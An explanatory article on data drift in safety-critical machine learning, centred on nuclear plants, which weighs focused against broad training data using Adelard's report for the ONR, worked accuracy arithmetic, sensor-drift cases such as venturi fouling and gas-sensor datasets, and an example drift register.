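# Data drift in safety-critical AI: choosing between focused and broad training data

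## What data drift is and why the choice of training data matters

Data drift is any change, after training, in the distribution of the data that a deployed machine-learning model is used on. In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, engineers fit a general-purpose formula to recorded examples instead of writing out the rules a program will follow. The resulting model reflects the conditions under which the examples were recorded. For example, a model fitted to five years of pump records from one power station reflects that station's pumps, instruments and working habits over those years. The data then drift as operators run the plant differently, engineers replace equipment and sensors age.

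Developers cannot prevent most data drift, but they do choose the training data. Focused training data concentrates on the conditions that developers expect most often at deployment. Broad training data covers a wider range of conditions, sites, periods or sensor states than they expect to meet. Focused data may give better results on the first day and worse ones later. Adelard, a British safety consultancy within NCC Group, described this tension in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

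### How a model learns, and where it learns best

A model might classify a cooling pump as healthy or faulty from four inputs: vibration, bearing temperature, motor current and reactor power. To train it, engineers collect past readings and label each one healthy or faulty, perhaps using maintenance records. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program runs the readings through the formula and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's answers are compared with the labels. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times.

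In the simplest case the loss is an average over the n training examples:

L = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n]

Each operating condition therefore counts in proportion to its share of the examples. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 examples come from full power and 50 from low power. An adjustment that reduces the error on every full-power example by one unit and increases it on every low-power example by ten lowers the total error by 950 − 500 = 450 units, so the training program keeps it. The boundary between healthy and faulty is also less certain with 50 examples than with 950. Adelard accordingly expects an AI component to perform better in the regions that occur more often in its training data. This is only a tendency, since an easy condition may need very few examples.

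### What a test score measures

Developers usually test a model on a portion of the data that they held back from training. Adelard recommends that the two portions have a similar profile, but cautions that a good score is evidence that the model fits the data, not that it will behave as intended once deployed, because any systematic gap in the original data set is present in both portions. Similarly, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens* that a model can score well on held-back data from the same period as its training data and fail on later inputs.

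Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen even when nothing about the model changes. Suppose the pump classifier is right 99% of the time at full power, the common state, and 80% of the time at low power, the rare one. If the test data contains the two states in a 95/5 mix, the overall score is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.05%.

Now the station begins to follow demand on the grid and spends 30% of its time at low power:

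0.70 × 99% + 0.30 × 80% = 93.3%.

Accuracy has dropped by less than five percentage points, but the model now makes 670 mistakes in every 10,000 readings, up from 195. Low-power readings accounted for 100 of the original 195 mistakes, although they made up only one reading in twenty, and they account for 600 of the 670. If they shrank to 1% of readings, accuracy would rise to 98.81% without any improvement to the model.

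So the 98.05% figure depends on both the model and the mix of inputs. We can calculate the accuracy on another mix from the 99% and 80% figures, but not from the 98.05% alone. This calculation works only if those two figures stay the same, and some kinds of drift change them.

### Three kinds of drift

Let X stand for the inputs (the pump readings) and Y for the correct output (healthy or faulty). P(X) is then how often each combination of readings occurs, and P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the readings, which is the relation that a classifier approximates. P(X|Y) runs in the opposite direction and describes the readings that a healthy or a faulty pump produces. The joint distribution of readings and outcomes can be split up in two equivalent ways:

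P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines dataset shift as any change in P(X,Y), which is data drift in its widest sense. The kinds of drift differ in which factor of P(X,Y) changes and which stays fixed.

Input shift, which researchers usually call covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. When the station starts to follow grid demand, for example, low-power readings become more common, but the correct answer for any given set of readings does not change. A classifier that already gave the best possible answer to every input would not need updating, but *Shift Happens* points out that any other classifier can under-perform. This includes real classifiers, whose errors cluster in the sparse parts of their training data.

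The kind of drift that affects a model depends partly on which inputs its designers chose. The pump example counts as input shift only because reactor power is among the inputs. Suppose the designers had left power out, and a vibration level that is normal at low power signals a fault at full power. If the reactor then ran at low power more often, that vibration level would be less likely to mean a fault, so P(Y|X) would change.

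A changed relation, usually called concept drift or concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now calls for a different output. Suppose engineers fit the pumps with a new type of bearing that vibrates more when healthy. Readings that used to indicate a fault are now normal, so even the model's 99% performance at full power can collapse. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example: certain patchy patterns on chest X-rays that counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards call for the label COVID-19 pneumonia. Such a change can occur while P(X) stays the same, in which case someone who compared the readings before and after, without knowing the true state of the pumps, would see no difference.

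Outcome-mix shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. The pumps grow old together and faults become more common, but a faulty pump still vibrates in the way faulty pumps always did. (Researchers write of label shift, prior shift or, in medicine, prevalence shift.) The effect on the right answer can be large. Suppose a certain vibration pattern appears in 90% of readings from faulty pumps and 5% of readings from healthy ones. When 1% of readings come from faulty pumps, the probability of a fault given the pattern is

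(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%.

When 10% of readings come from faulty pumps, the same calculation gives a 67% chance that the pump is faulty, so the most likely diagnosis for an identical reading has switched from healthy to faulty. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* describes the same effect in a pandemic, when a patient's symptoms are more likely than before to mean they have the disease.

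P(Y|X) therefore changes in outcome-mix shift too, which can make it hard to distinguish from a changed relation. The two differ in P(X|Y), which stays the same for the ageing pumps because they show their faults in the old way, but changes for the pumps with new bearings. In outcome-mix shift, an engineer who knows the new fault rate can, in principle, correct the model's outputs with the arithmetic above. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between inputs and outputs has changed in an unknown way.

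The terminology is not settled, so readers of a safety document on drift should check how it defines its terms. Researchers who work on data streams often use "concept drift" for every kind of change, according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reserves that term for changes in P(Y|X) and calls a change in P(X) "feature drift". In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) use "data drift" to mean that the original data no longer represents the operational data. They use "model drift" to mean that the model no longer represents the underlying phenomenon, which is close to a change in P(Y|X). According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023),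 the literature often does not specify whether the distributions that a formal definition leaves out stay fixed or change.

Real drift also tends to combine these kinds, as Holzinger and Colletti note. The new bearings would change what a vibration reading implies, but they would probably also raise the average vibration and lower the fault rate, so P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) would all change in the same week. Sensor drift, a gradual change in a sensor's reading that does not reflect a change in the quantity measured, similarly affects both P(X) and P(Y|X). If the vibration sensor slowly comes to read high, high readings become more frequent and each is weaker evidence of a fault. The three categories are therefore more useful for working out what has gone wrong and what might fix it than for classifying events.

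### Frozen models and models that keep learning

One apparent answer to data drift is a continuously learning model, which keeps adjusting its parameters in operation using the data it receives. A frozen model (Adelard's term is "pre-trained") finishes learning before deployment, and its parameters stay fixed until somebody issues a new version.

Adelard acknowledges that continuous learning is attractive where inputs change slowly over time. But the model in service soon differs from the one that was tested, and CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete when a system adapts. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change in behaviour would be safe. It makes the usual assumption in safety work that models are frozen, except where it states otherwise.

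Freezing a model fixes its behaviour, but its surroundings can still change. Adelard concludes that even models with a fixed state are substantially more sensitive than conventional systems to changes in the system and environment around them. Operators who found the model reliable in its first year may keep trusting it because of that experience, even after drift has made their trust unfounded. Until the next version arrives, the model's only preparation for changes in the plant is its original training data.

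### The trade-off as Adelard states it

Adelard argues that AI is more exposed to drift than conventional software, starting with how engineers specify each. Designers of a conventional system write requirements for its complete operating environment and build it to function correctly throughout. A circuit that stops a pump when its bearing passes 90 °C makes the same comparison whether that happens once a year or every afternoon. Regulators expect the same coverage from a system that contains AI, but training produces a model that favours frequent conditions. Claims about the model's performance are also likely to depend on the distribution of inputs, as the 98.05% figure did.

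Data drift can also affect conventional systems. A cut-out will fail if its temperature sensor reads low, however carefully its requirements were written. Adelard claims only that AI systems are more susceptible. They are more susceptible because changes in how often different inputs occur can degrade a learned model's overall performance but don't affect the cut-out.

Adelard therefore believes that a description of the operating environment must include the distribution of inputs as well as their limits. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is allowed to work, for instance reactor power between 20% and 100%. Standards call this the operational design domain, and Adelard's glossary includes the distribution of inputs in that term. The operating distribution is how often each condition inside the domain occurs. When the share of low-power running at the station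 in the example rose from 5% to 30%, every reading stayed inside the domain, so an alarm set on the limits would not have gone off even though the error rate more than tripled.

According to Adelard, more focused training data might make a system perform better when it enters service but leave it more susceptible to drift. Data spread across a wider range of inputs might make the system more robust to changes in distribution but less accurate. Developers may therefore have to trade accuracy at deployment against the ability to maintain it.

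Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the classifier above, with 99% at full power and 80% at low power, was trained on focused data, and that broader data would have given 97% at full power and 92% at low power.

| Share of readings at low power | Focused model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.05% | 96.75% |
| 30% | 93.3% | 95.5% |

The focused model performs better at launch, but the broad model overtakes it after the change. They perform equally well on average when low power makes up one reading in seven, or about 14%. On these numbers, the choice depends on how the plant is expected to run over the life of the model. It also depends on whether a mistake at low power is more dangerous than one at full power, which an average over all readings doesn't reflect.

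Adelard does not settle whether broader data must reduce accuracy. It hedges its argument with "may" and "might" and offers no measurements. It does not compare models trained on focused and broad data, or estimate how much accuracy is lost with broader data and how much longer that accuracy lasts. The passage ends with a call for research into the risks of AI systems that change over time. Elsewhere in the same document, Adelard treats some departure from the expected mix as sensible. Training data that exactly matches operating conditions gives confidence that the model will meet its requirements there, but it contains few unusual events, so the developers of a leak detector might deliberately over-represent leaks.

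The nuclear industry is not well placed to measure the trade-off between focused and broad training data from its own experience, so for now measurements have to come largely from other fields. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion document, notes that the likelihood of failure on inputs outside the training distribution may be very difficult to estimate and may itself change over time. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

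## Listing what can change over the system's life

Developers who want their training data to stay useful for years must first work out what is likely to change in that time. A drift register is a table of those changes, with one row for each cause. Each row lists the inputs the cause affects, the kind of drift it produces, its likely size and speed, and whether it arrives suddenly or gradually. It also lists how staff would notice the change and what hazard follows if they miss it.

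Developers can compile the register by tracing each model input back to the plant. For a steam-pressure input, for example, a narrow tube connects the steam pipe to a transmitter, which turns the pressure into an electrical signal. Software then converts the signal to bar, averages it and stores it. Deposits may block the tube, the transmitter may drift, and an engineer may change the averaging. Developers need to trace the labels in the same way, because a faulty reference instrument gives the model wrong answers to learn from.

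The size column is most useful if it gives the effect on the model's output as well as the error in the input. For small errors,

change in output ≈ (slope for input 1 × error in input 1) + (slope for input 2 × error in input 2) + …

where each slope is the change in the output per unit change in that input. Suppose a model's estimate of flow rises by 0.4% for every 1% rise in the steam-pressure reading. A transmitter that reads 0.5% high then raises the estimate by about 0.2%. Averaging four transmitters would typically halve the error if they drifted independently, but it would remove very little if all four were the same model and aged in the same way.

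### Fouling of flow meters

Nuclear plants offer a well-documented example of sensor drift in the meters that measure feedwater, the water that pumps send to the steam generators to boil. The usual meter is a venturi, a section of pipe with a narrow throat. Water speeds up in the throat and its pressure falls, and the plant computer calculates the flow from the pressure drop. Zuffa and Smith, in *AMAG Feedwater Measurement Primer*, give the formula that connects this flow to reactor power:

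power = mass flow × (heat content of the steam leaving − heat content of the water entering).

A 1% overestimate of flow therefore becomes a 1% overestimate of power, or 30 MW in a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat.

An error of about that size occurred at Unit 3 of the Ringhals plant in Sweden. Hedberg and Nilsson (2011) tried to explain it in *Venturi Fouling and What Can Cause an Overestimate of the Flow Rate*. Magnetite, an iron oxide, builds up on the walls of the venturi and makes it read high. Operators then reduce the real flow until the reading returns to its usual value, so the plant produces less power than its licence allows. The Ginna plant in New York State had a similar problem in the early 1980s. According to *Acoustic flow measurement optimizes power output at Rochester Gas and Electric*, its owner noticed a small loss of output a few months into each operating cycle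 and eventually suspected both feedwater venturis.

These cases matter for the "how noticed" column because a check on the flow reading alone would have found nothing unusual. Operators were holding that reading steady. The drift showed up in the electrical output, which nobody was adjusting to match a target.

The cause of the error is less certain than the error itself. Zuffa and Smith attribute it to impurities that partly block the pressure tap at the throat over a fuel cycle of 12 to 18 months. Hedberg and Nilsson considered several possible causes, including deposits around the taps. They calculated that a 1% error would require an even layer about 0.5 mm thick or ordinary roughness equivalent to about 0.7 mm, and neither matched the deposits seen on inspection. Relying largely on simulation, they concluded that flowing water had shaped the thin deposit into regular ripples, which cause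 far more friction than their height would suggest.

In the same simulations, ripples in both the venturi and the pipe leading to it made the flow read 0.83% high, while ripples in the pipe alone made it read 1.24% low. If the simulations are right, cleaning only the venturi could shift the error by about two percentage points in a single outage and reverse its sign. The low reading is more dangerous, since operators who trusted it could run the reactor above its licensed power. Hydrazine, which plants inject into the feedwater, also dissolves some of the magnetite and brings the reading back towards its original calibration. A register entry of only "rises 1% per cycle" would leave out the effects of both cleaning and hydrazine.

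### Calibration drift in pressure transmitters

Most plants already hold the data they need to estimate how far a pressure instrument drifts. At each calibration, technicians record the error they find and the error they leave after adjustment. The drift over the interval is

drift = error as found now − error as left last time.

Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant's *Instrument Drift Analysis* applies this method to one type of pressure switch and aims for a "95%/95%" tolerance interval over 30 months. That is a range which, with 95% confidence, contains at least 95% of the drifts that such switches will show. Suppose 30 pairs of records give an average drift of +0.05% of span (the instrument's measuring range) and a standard deviation of 0.20%. For 30 roughly normally distributed values the standard multiplier is about 2.55, so the interval is

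0.05% ± 2.55 × 0.20%, or from −0.46% to +0.56% of span.

Monticello limits its result to one model of switch and requires an evaluation of operating and environmental conditions before anyone uses the figure elsewhere. Estimates in a register need the same caution, because an estimate for one make of transmitter in a cool room is weak evidence about another make next to a steam line.

It is harder to tell whether the drift grows with time. FPC, a Florida utility, proposed regressing the size of the drift, ignoring its sign, against the calibration interval. Ignoring the sign makes sense because some instruments drift upwards and others downwards, so their average can stay near zero while individual errors grow. But FPC warned that calibration intervals tend to cluster. If nearly every record covers 18 months, the regression may show no trend because there are almost no short or long intervals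 to compare. Such a result is not evidence that a transmitter will be stable for five years.

Manufacturers' figures help estimate how a sensor's surroundings affect its readings. *To calibrate or not to calibrate pressure transmitters*, a worked example on the manufacturer's forum Emerson Exchange 365, considers a high-accuracy transmitter whose surrounding temperature varies by 50°F (28°C) either way. It gives a temperature effect of ±0.061% of span, and a total of about ±0.075% once static pressure and basic accuracy are included. These figures leave out long-term drift, so it needs a separate entry in the register.

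Some failures also differ in kind from slow drift. Many transmitters pass the process pressure to the sensing element through sealed oil, and a leak can make the response slow as well as wrong. According to a synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, a test programme studied this fault in Rosemount transmitters. The programme found that calibration and response-time tests every 18 to 24 months were adequate for managing normal ageing, which does not mean that they catch every fault in time.

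The register should also record the direction of drift, because an average near zero can hide drift that makes a hazardous condition look safer than it is. Engineers call this non-conservative drift. AMS Corporation's *Online Monitoring Technology to Extend Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2021) reproduces a question in which the NRC observed that past comparisons with manual calibration contained a small number of such cases.

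### Gas sensors and the 36-month dataset

Metal-oxide gas sensors drift much more. They contain a heated film whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021), Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues attribute drift mainly to ageing, in which the surface reorganises over time, and poisoning, in which earlier gases or contaminants bind to it. Changes in humidity, temperature and air pressure also affect the reading.

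Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, measured 62 metal oxide gas sensors over a year. In clean air, the standard deviation of a sensor's readings divided by their mean was between 0.38% and 1.21% within a day, depending on the sensor, and between 26% and 41% over the year. The sensors that were steadiest within a day were not noticeably steadier over the year (the correlation was −0.08), so a short acceptance test would not have helped in choosing stable ones. A 2025 review, *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems*, notes that drift can make a gas-recognition model obsolete within months. The percentages for gas sensors can't be applied to a pressure transmitter, but they show that one day's data can be very misleading about variation over a longer period.

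The best-known record of this kind of drift comes from Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, who exposed the same sensor array to six gases over three years. According to Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015), in *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*, a 60 ml chamber held 16 sensors of four types. For each measurement, the equipment passed clean air over them for 50 seconds, then one gas for 100 seconds, then clean air again for 200 seconds. The 13,910 measurements are divided into ten batches by date, and later researchers usually train a model on early batches and test it on later ones. When Liu and Tang (2013) did this in *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, accuracy fell as the time between training and test data grew. Some of the drift came from something other than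 normal use. According to Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, the experimenters deliberately left a five-month gap so that the sensors would become contaminated.

Sensor drift may not explain all of the fall in accuracy, because the mix of gases also changed. Toluene made up 74 of 445 measurements in the first batch and 5 of 1,244 in the second, and was absent from the next three. It then made up 467 of the 2,300 measurements in batch six. *Anchor PCA* (2026) describes the batches as strongly imbalanced, and Liu and Tang left toluene out of their main comparison because almost a year of data was missing. A model tested on later batches is therefore exposed to both outcome-mix shift and sensor drift.

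A more serious problem affects a different dataset, which Vergara and another group of colleagues published in 2013. They recorded ten gases in a wind tunnel over 16 months with 72 sensors. Dennler and colleagues checked the timestamps and found that the experimenters had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, instead of alternating them. The sensors' clean-air readings had drifted between blocks, so each gas had a characteristic starting reading. A simple classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of each recording, about 20 seconds before anyone released the gas.

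Subtracting the starting value, a standard correction, did not fully remove the clue, and the classifier was still clearly better than chance five seconds into the recording. Dennler and colleagues then chose three gases measured close together in time and the sensors that drifted least. After the correction, accuracy on this subset began near the chance level of 33% and rose to slightly above 60% once the gas arrived. The researchers identified at least 17 publications whose results the flaw may have inflated.

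One of the critics, Jordi Fonollosa, had helped to create both datasets. According to his description of the 36-month experiment, the gases entered the chamber in random order, so the wind-tunnel criticism does not directly apply. But outsiders would find the order hard to check because, as Wörner and colleagues point out, the 36-month dataset contains only processed features and no raw recordings, whereas the wind-tunnel files included the exact time of each measurement.

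The same mistake is easy to make in a power plant. If most of the fault examples come from 2019 and most of the healthy ones from 2022, a model can tell them apart by the sensor drift between those years. It will score very well in testing but may have learned nothing about faults. Developers therefore need the date of every training example and the calibration history of the sensors that produced it.

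Replacing a sensor changes the data in a different way, as a step on a known date. The new sensor may have a different offset, noise level or response time even when it passes calibration, and it may drift at a different rate. In the wind-tunnel array, one sensor model drifted more than the others, although all had been through the same experiment.

### Wear, modifications and new operating modes

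Readings can also change because the plant has changed, even when the sensors are accurate. Deposits on steam-generator tubes hinder heat transfer and can lower the steam pressure. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, reports that one plant lost nearly 80 psi (about 5.5 bar), mainly because of such deposits. Chemical cleaning restored most of the pressure. A drifting transmitter could cause a similar fall in the reading, but recalibration would correct only the transmitter. The register needs a separate row for each cause and a check that distinguishes them, such as comparison with an independent pressure gauge.

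Drift can also follow the operating cycle. *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes models that estimate a leak in a reactor coolant pump from 53 plant variables. Each model learned from a separate simulator dataset for the beginning, middle or end of life, so it had a fairly narrow set of conditions to learn. In service, someone would have to decide when to switch from one model to the next.

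The same signal may change both gradually and suddenly. For *Online Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Power Plants via Hybrid Concept Drift* (2025), a team at Tsinghua University simulated a gas-cooled reactor under continuous operator disturbance and divided the record of reactor power into nine segments. The first four were stable, the median rose steadily through the fifth to seventh, and the last two jumped to a higher and more variable level. It is therefore better for a register to describe each phase of such a disturbance than to label the whole disturbance "sudden" or "gradual".

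A new operating mode can simultaneously change what several instruments' readings mean. NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-41* (1996) describes a reactor that ran for 30 minutes with colder cooling water than normal after its feedwater temperature fell. The neutron detectors showed about 100% power. The plant's heat-balance calculation gave about 102%, and detectors for nitrogen-16, a radioactive isotope that forms in the cooling water as it passes through the core, gave about 106%. The operators then reduced power until every indication was below 100%.

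Instruments can disagree in this way even when they are all working properly. Cold water is denser and stops more neutrons before they reach the detectors outside the reactor vessel, so the detectors read low. The NRC added that the venturi-based flow measurement might be inaccurate with cold feedwater, and that the average coolant temperature was no longer a reliable guide to power. A developer training a model on this event would first have to choose which of the three figures to use as the label.

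Planned modifications are easier to anticipate. Engineers know months ahead when they will replace a pump or refit a turbine, so the register can include the date. But they don't yet have operating data from the modified plant. They can estimate the change from the design or from a sister plant, but neither estimate will include every difference.

### Seasons and surroundings

Nine Mile Point, a nuclear plant in New York State, takes its cooling water from Lake Ontario. Ecolab, which sells water treatment, reports in its case study *Condenser cleanliness program saves electric utility over $1 million* that the lake's monthly average temperature ranges from about 2°C to 24°C. Warmer cooling water raises the pressure in the condenser, where exhaust steam turns back into water, so the turbine generates less electricity from the same amount of steam.

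This is mostly input shift if cooling-water temperature is one of the model's inputs. Otherwise, the relation between inputs and output appears to change with the seasons, as it would for the pump classifier without reactor power. The effect of wear also varies with the season. Ecolab notes that condenser fouling has little effect in the cooler months. A model trained on data from those months could learn that fouling hardly matters, even if the data are otherwise sound.

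One year of data covers every season, but it cannot separate the effect of the season from that of ageing, because the sensors are six months older in July than in January. Comparing one July with another takes at least two years of data, and more years help because the weather varies. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* found both patterns in an electronic nose that ran from 2009 to 2017, where sensor resistance showed clear yearly and daily cycles on top of a slow drift that eventually levelled off.

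### Upstream software and changes in the people served

Data can drift even when no sensor is faulty. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries et al., 2023) tested a commercial AI on three years of past images from a British screening programme. After the clinics upgraded the software on their mammography machines, the share of women the AI would have recalled for further tests about tripled. Each software version needed its own decision threshold. The study was retrospective, so the AI did not recall any real patients, but in a live service the same upgrade could have overwhelmed the clinic with unnecessary appointments.

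The upgrade was scheduled and approved, as similar changes at a power plant would be. For example, a control-system update might replace one-minute averages with ten-second averages. The mean reading barely changes, but the values become noisier, and a model that relies on small fluctuations may mistake the extra noise for a fault. The staff who install the update may not know that the model exists, so the register should name the owner of each upstream system and require that person to warn the model's owner before a change.

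The other case had no such warning. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the alert used signs such as fever to identify patients at risk. COVID-19 brought in many patients whose fever had a different cause, and the system produced false alerts. The mix of patients had changed, and fever had become a less reliable sign of sepsis. Nobody could reasonably have listed this particular virus in advance, but the hospital could have listed something broader, such as "a new disease produces the same symptoms". That entry could have prompted it to decide beforehand who had the authority to turn the alert off.

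The people working at an industrial plant can change too. A new shift crew may start pumps in a different order. Labels can also drift if a new maintenance engineer records a bearing as "faulty" when the previous one would have called it "worn".

### Effects of the AI's own advice

Adelard lists predicting when components need maintenance and optimising control parameters among the possible nuclear uses of machine learning. In both uses, people or controllers act on the model's output, and their actions change the data the plant produces next.

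Suppose a model warns that a pump with high vibration will fail within a month, so engineers replace the bearing and the pump does not fail. If developers later retrain the model on these records without noting the repair, they will give it an example of high vibration followed by a healthy pump. The better the warnings work, the more misleading examples like this the records will contain. The remedy is to record each intervention and the advice that prompted it.

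Operators can also change the data by acting on the model's estimates. The operators at Ringhals adjusted the real flow to keep a faulty reading constant, and they would do the same with a faulty estimate from a model. If the estimate is 1% high and they hold it at 100%, the real flow settles at about 99%. The data then cluster around 99% and contain few examples at higher or lower flows that might expose the error. An independent measurement can break this feedback loop if nobody has calibrated it against the model.

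### An example register for a virtual sensor

A virtual sensor is a model that estimates a physical quantity from other measurements. The one in this example estimates feedwater flow from steam pressure, feedwater temperature, condenser pressure and electrical output, as a cross-check on the venturi. Its developers used past venturi readings as training labels. The plant is imaginary, but the magnitudes come from the cases above where available.

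| Cause | Data affected | Kind of drift | Size and speed | How staff would notice | Hazard if missed | Could training data cover it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-pressure transmitter loses calibration | Steam pressure | Input shift and changed relation | Gradual; size from calibration records; steps back at recalibration | Other pressure channels disagree | Estimate reads low and real power exceeds the limit | Yes, within the recorded range of drift |
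| Venturi fouls, then a crew cleans it | Labels | Changed relation | About +1% over 12–18 months; may jump to about −1% after cleaning | Electrical output falls at constant indicated flow; another type of meter disagrees | Model reproduces the venturi's error | Partly, if an independent meter supplies the labels |
| Lake temperature changes | Condenser pressure, electrical output | Mostly input shift | About 2–24°C each year; gradual | Errors recur in the same months | Poor estimates in unusually hot or cold weeks | Yes, with several full years of data |
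| Feedwater heater fails | Feedwater temperature, electrical output | Input shift and possibly changed relation | Sudden; power indications may differ by several percentage points | Feedwater temperature falls; indications disagree | Operators misjudge power during a disturbance | Partly, from simulation and past events |
| Control-system update alters scaling or averaging | Potentially every input | Changed relation | Sudden, on a known date; size unknown | Change notice; comparison before and after the update | Several inputs are wrong at once | No |
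| Operators adjust the plant to match the estimate | All inputs and future labels | Input shift; later a changed relation | Begins at deployment and grows with reliance on the model | Independent flow measurement; log of operator actions | The plant follows the error and conceals it | No |

The case for broad training data is strongest for the transmitter and lake rows, because those changes have happened before and will probably happen again within a range the developers can estimate. The developers can gather examples from several years, or add realistic calibration errors to existing readings. For the heater failure they may have only a few real events, so much depends on whether the simulator reproduces both the plant's behaviour and the instruments' errors.

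Broader data alone does not solve the venturi problem. If the developers add five more years of data that use the same fouled meter as the reference, the model will learn the fouling more thoroughly. They would do better to collect a smaller set of readings against an independent meter, including some from just before and just after cleaning.

Before deployment, developers have no examples of the particular software update or of how operators will respond to the model. They can simulate some versions of both, but they would be guessing at the details, so the plant will have to rely mainly on change notices, independent measurements and a fresh check of the model when either occurs. The register will also need revision after each outage or major update, since the crew may have removed one cause of drift and introduced another.

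## When broader training data costs accuracy, and when it does not

A drift register shows which changes broader training data could cover in advance. Adelard suggests that covering them may reduce accuracy at deployment. This can happen if the model is too simple to fit the wider range, if the developers have too few examples to cover it, or if the plants and periods they combine require different answers to the same input. None of these problems is inevitable, and broad data sometimes improves accuracy even in the most common conditions.

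### A model too simple for the whole range

Suppose the true relation between an input x and an output y is y = x², and engineers fit a straight line to it. If the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is flat at y = 1/3, the average of x² over that range. If they are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the best line is flat at y = 4/3. The table gives each line's root-mean-square error, which is the square root of its average squared error.

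| Training inputs | Error on inputs from −1 to 1 | Error on inputs from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (focused) | 0.30 | 2.18 |
| −2 to 2 (broad) | 1.04 | 1.32 |

As in the trade-off Adelard describes, the focused line is much more accurate in the original range and much less accurate once the inputs move. The broad line's squared error is 1 higher in the original range and 3 lower in the new one, so the two lines have equal average squared error when a quarter of the inputs fall in the new range, between 1 and 2.

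Engineers can recover some of the lost accuracy by giving training examples unequal weights. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied models that cannot reproduce the true relation at any setting of their parameters, which statisticians call misspecified. For these, he showed that with enough data the best weight for each example is the ratio

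weight = how common the input is at deployment / how common it is in the training data.

If all inputs move to the range from 1 to 2, this rule gives a weight of 4 to the broad examples in that range and 0 to the rest. The refitted line, y = 3x − 2.17, has an error of 0.07 there, although its error in the old range rises to about 3.1. The rule cannot help the focused data set, which has no examples between 1 and 2. Engineers who keep broad data can therefore reweight it after the inputs shift, if they know the new range, and the table does not include this benefit.

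The conflict disappears if the engineers add a squared term to the model. Without noise, both data sets then give exactly y = x², and both models are right everywhere. Shimodaira found that equal weights are best in this case, again with enough data, and that with moderate samples the best weights fall between the two extremes.

With noise, the broad data set actually does better in both ranges. Suppose each value of y carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the engineers fit the curve to 100 evenly spaced readings. The typical gap between the fitted curve and the true one is then:

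| Training inputs | Error on inputs from −1 to 1 | Error on inputs from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (focused) | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| −2 to 2 (broad) | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The broad readings give a more accurate fit even in the range that the focused readings cover more densely, because widely spaced points determine the curvature better than closely spaced ones. This holds only because the model has the right form over the whole range. If the true relation bent sharply at 1.5, the broad readings would pull the fitted curve away from the true one between −1 and 1.

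Tian (2024) shows in lecture notes that, for a correctly specified linear model, the extra error on shifted inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The rate is the same without a shift, but the amount of data required can be very different. In the example above, the focused curve's average squared error is about 3/n in its own range and 61.5/n between 1 and 2, so it would need about 20 times as many readings to be as accurate there as in its own range.

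Developers cannot deal with input shift simply by choosing a very flexible model. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, accept that input shift affects the fitted parameters only when a model is too simple, but argue that an overly complex model has a huge variance, meaning that its answers depend heavily on which examples it happened to learn from. Using a polynomial with ten adjustable numbers instead of three would raise the average squared error at the training inputs from 3/n to 10/n, and the polynomial would usually do much worse outside them.

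Developers also can't easily tell when they have chosen the right level of complexity. The usual method is cross-validation, which repeats the held-back test on different parts of the data. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that the resulting score is heavily biased under input shift. Held-back readings between −1 and 1 would give the straight line an error of 0.30, far below its error of 2.18 after the shift.

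### A fixed amount of data spread over more conditions

Labelled examples cost money, and faults are rare, so developers often have to give up examples from one condition to include more from another. This reduces accuracy most when the conditions have nothing in common. Suppose a model makes a separate estimate for each operating state, and its squared error in each is the noise variance divided by the number of readings from that state. With 1,000 readings from a single state, the squared error is 1/1,000 of the noise variance. If the 1,000 readings are split evenly across ten states, the squared error in each is 1/100 of the noise variance, and the typical error is about 3.2 times as large.

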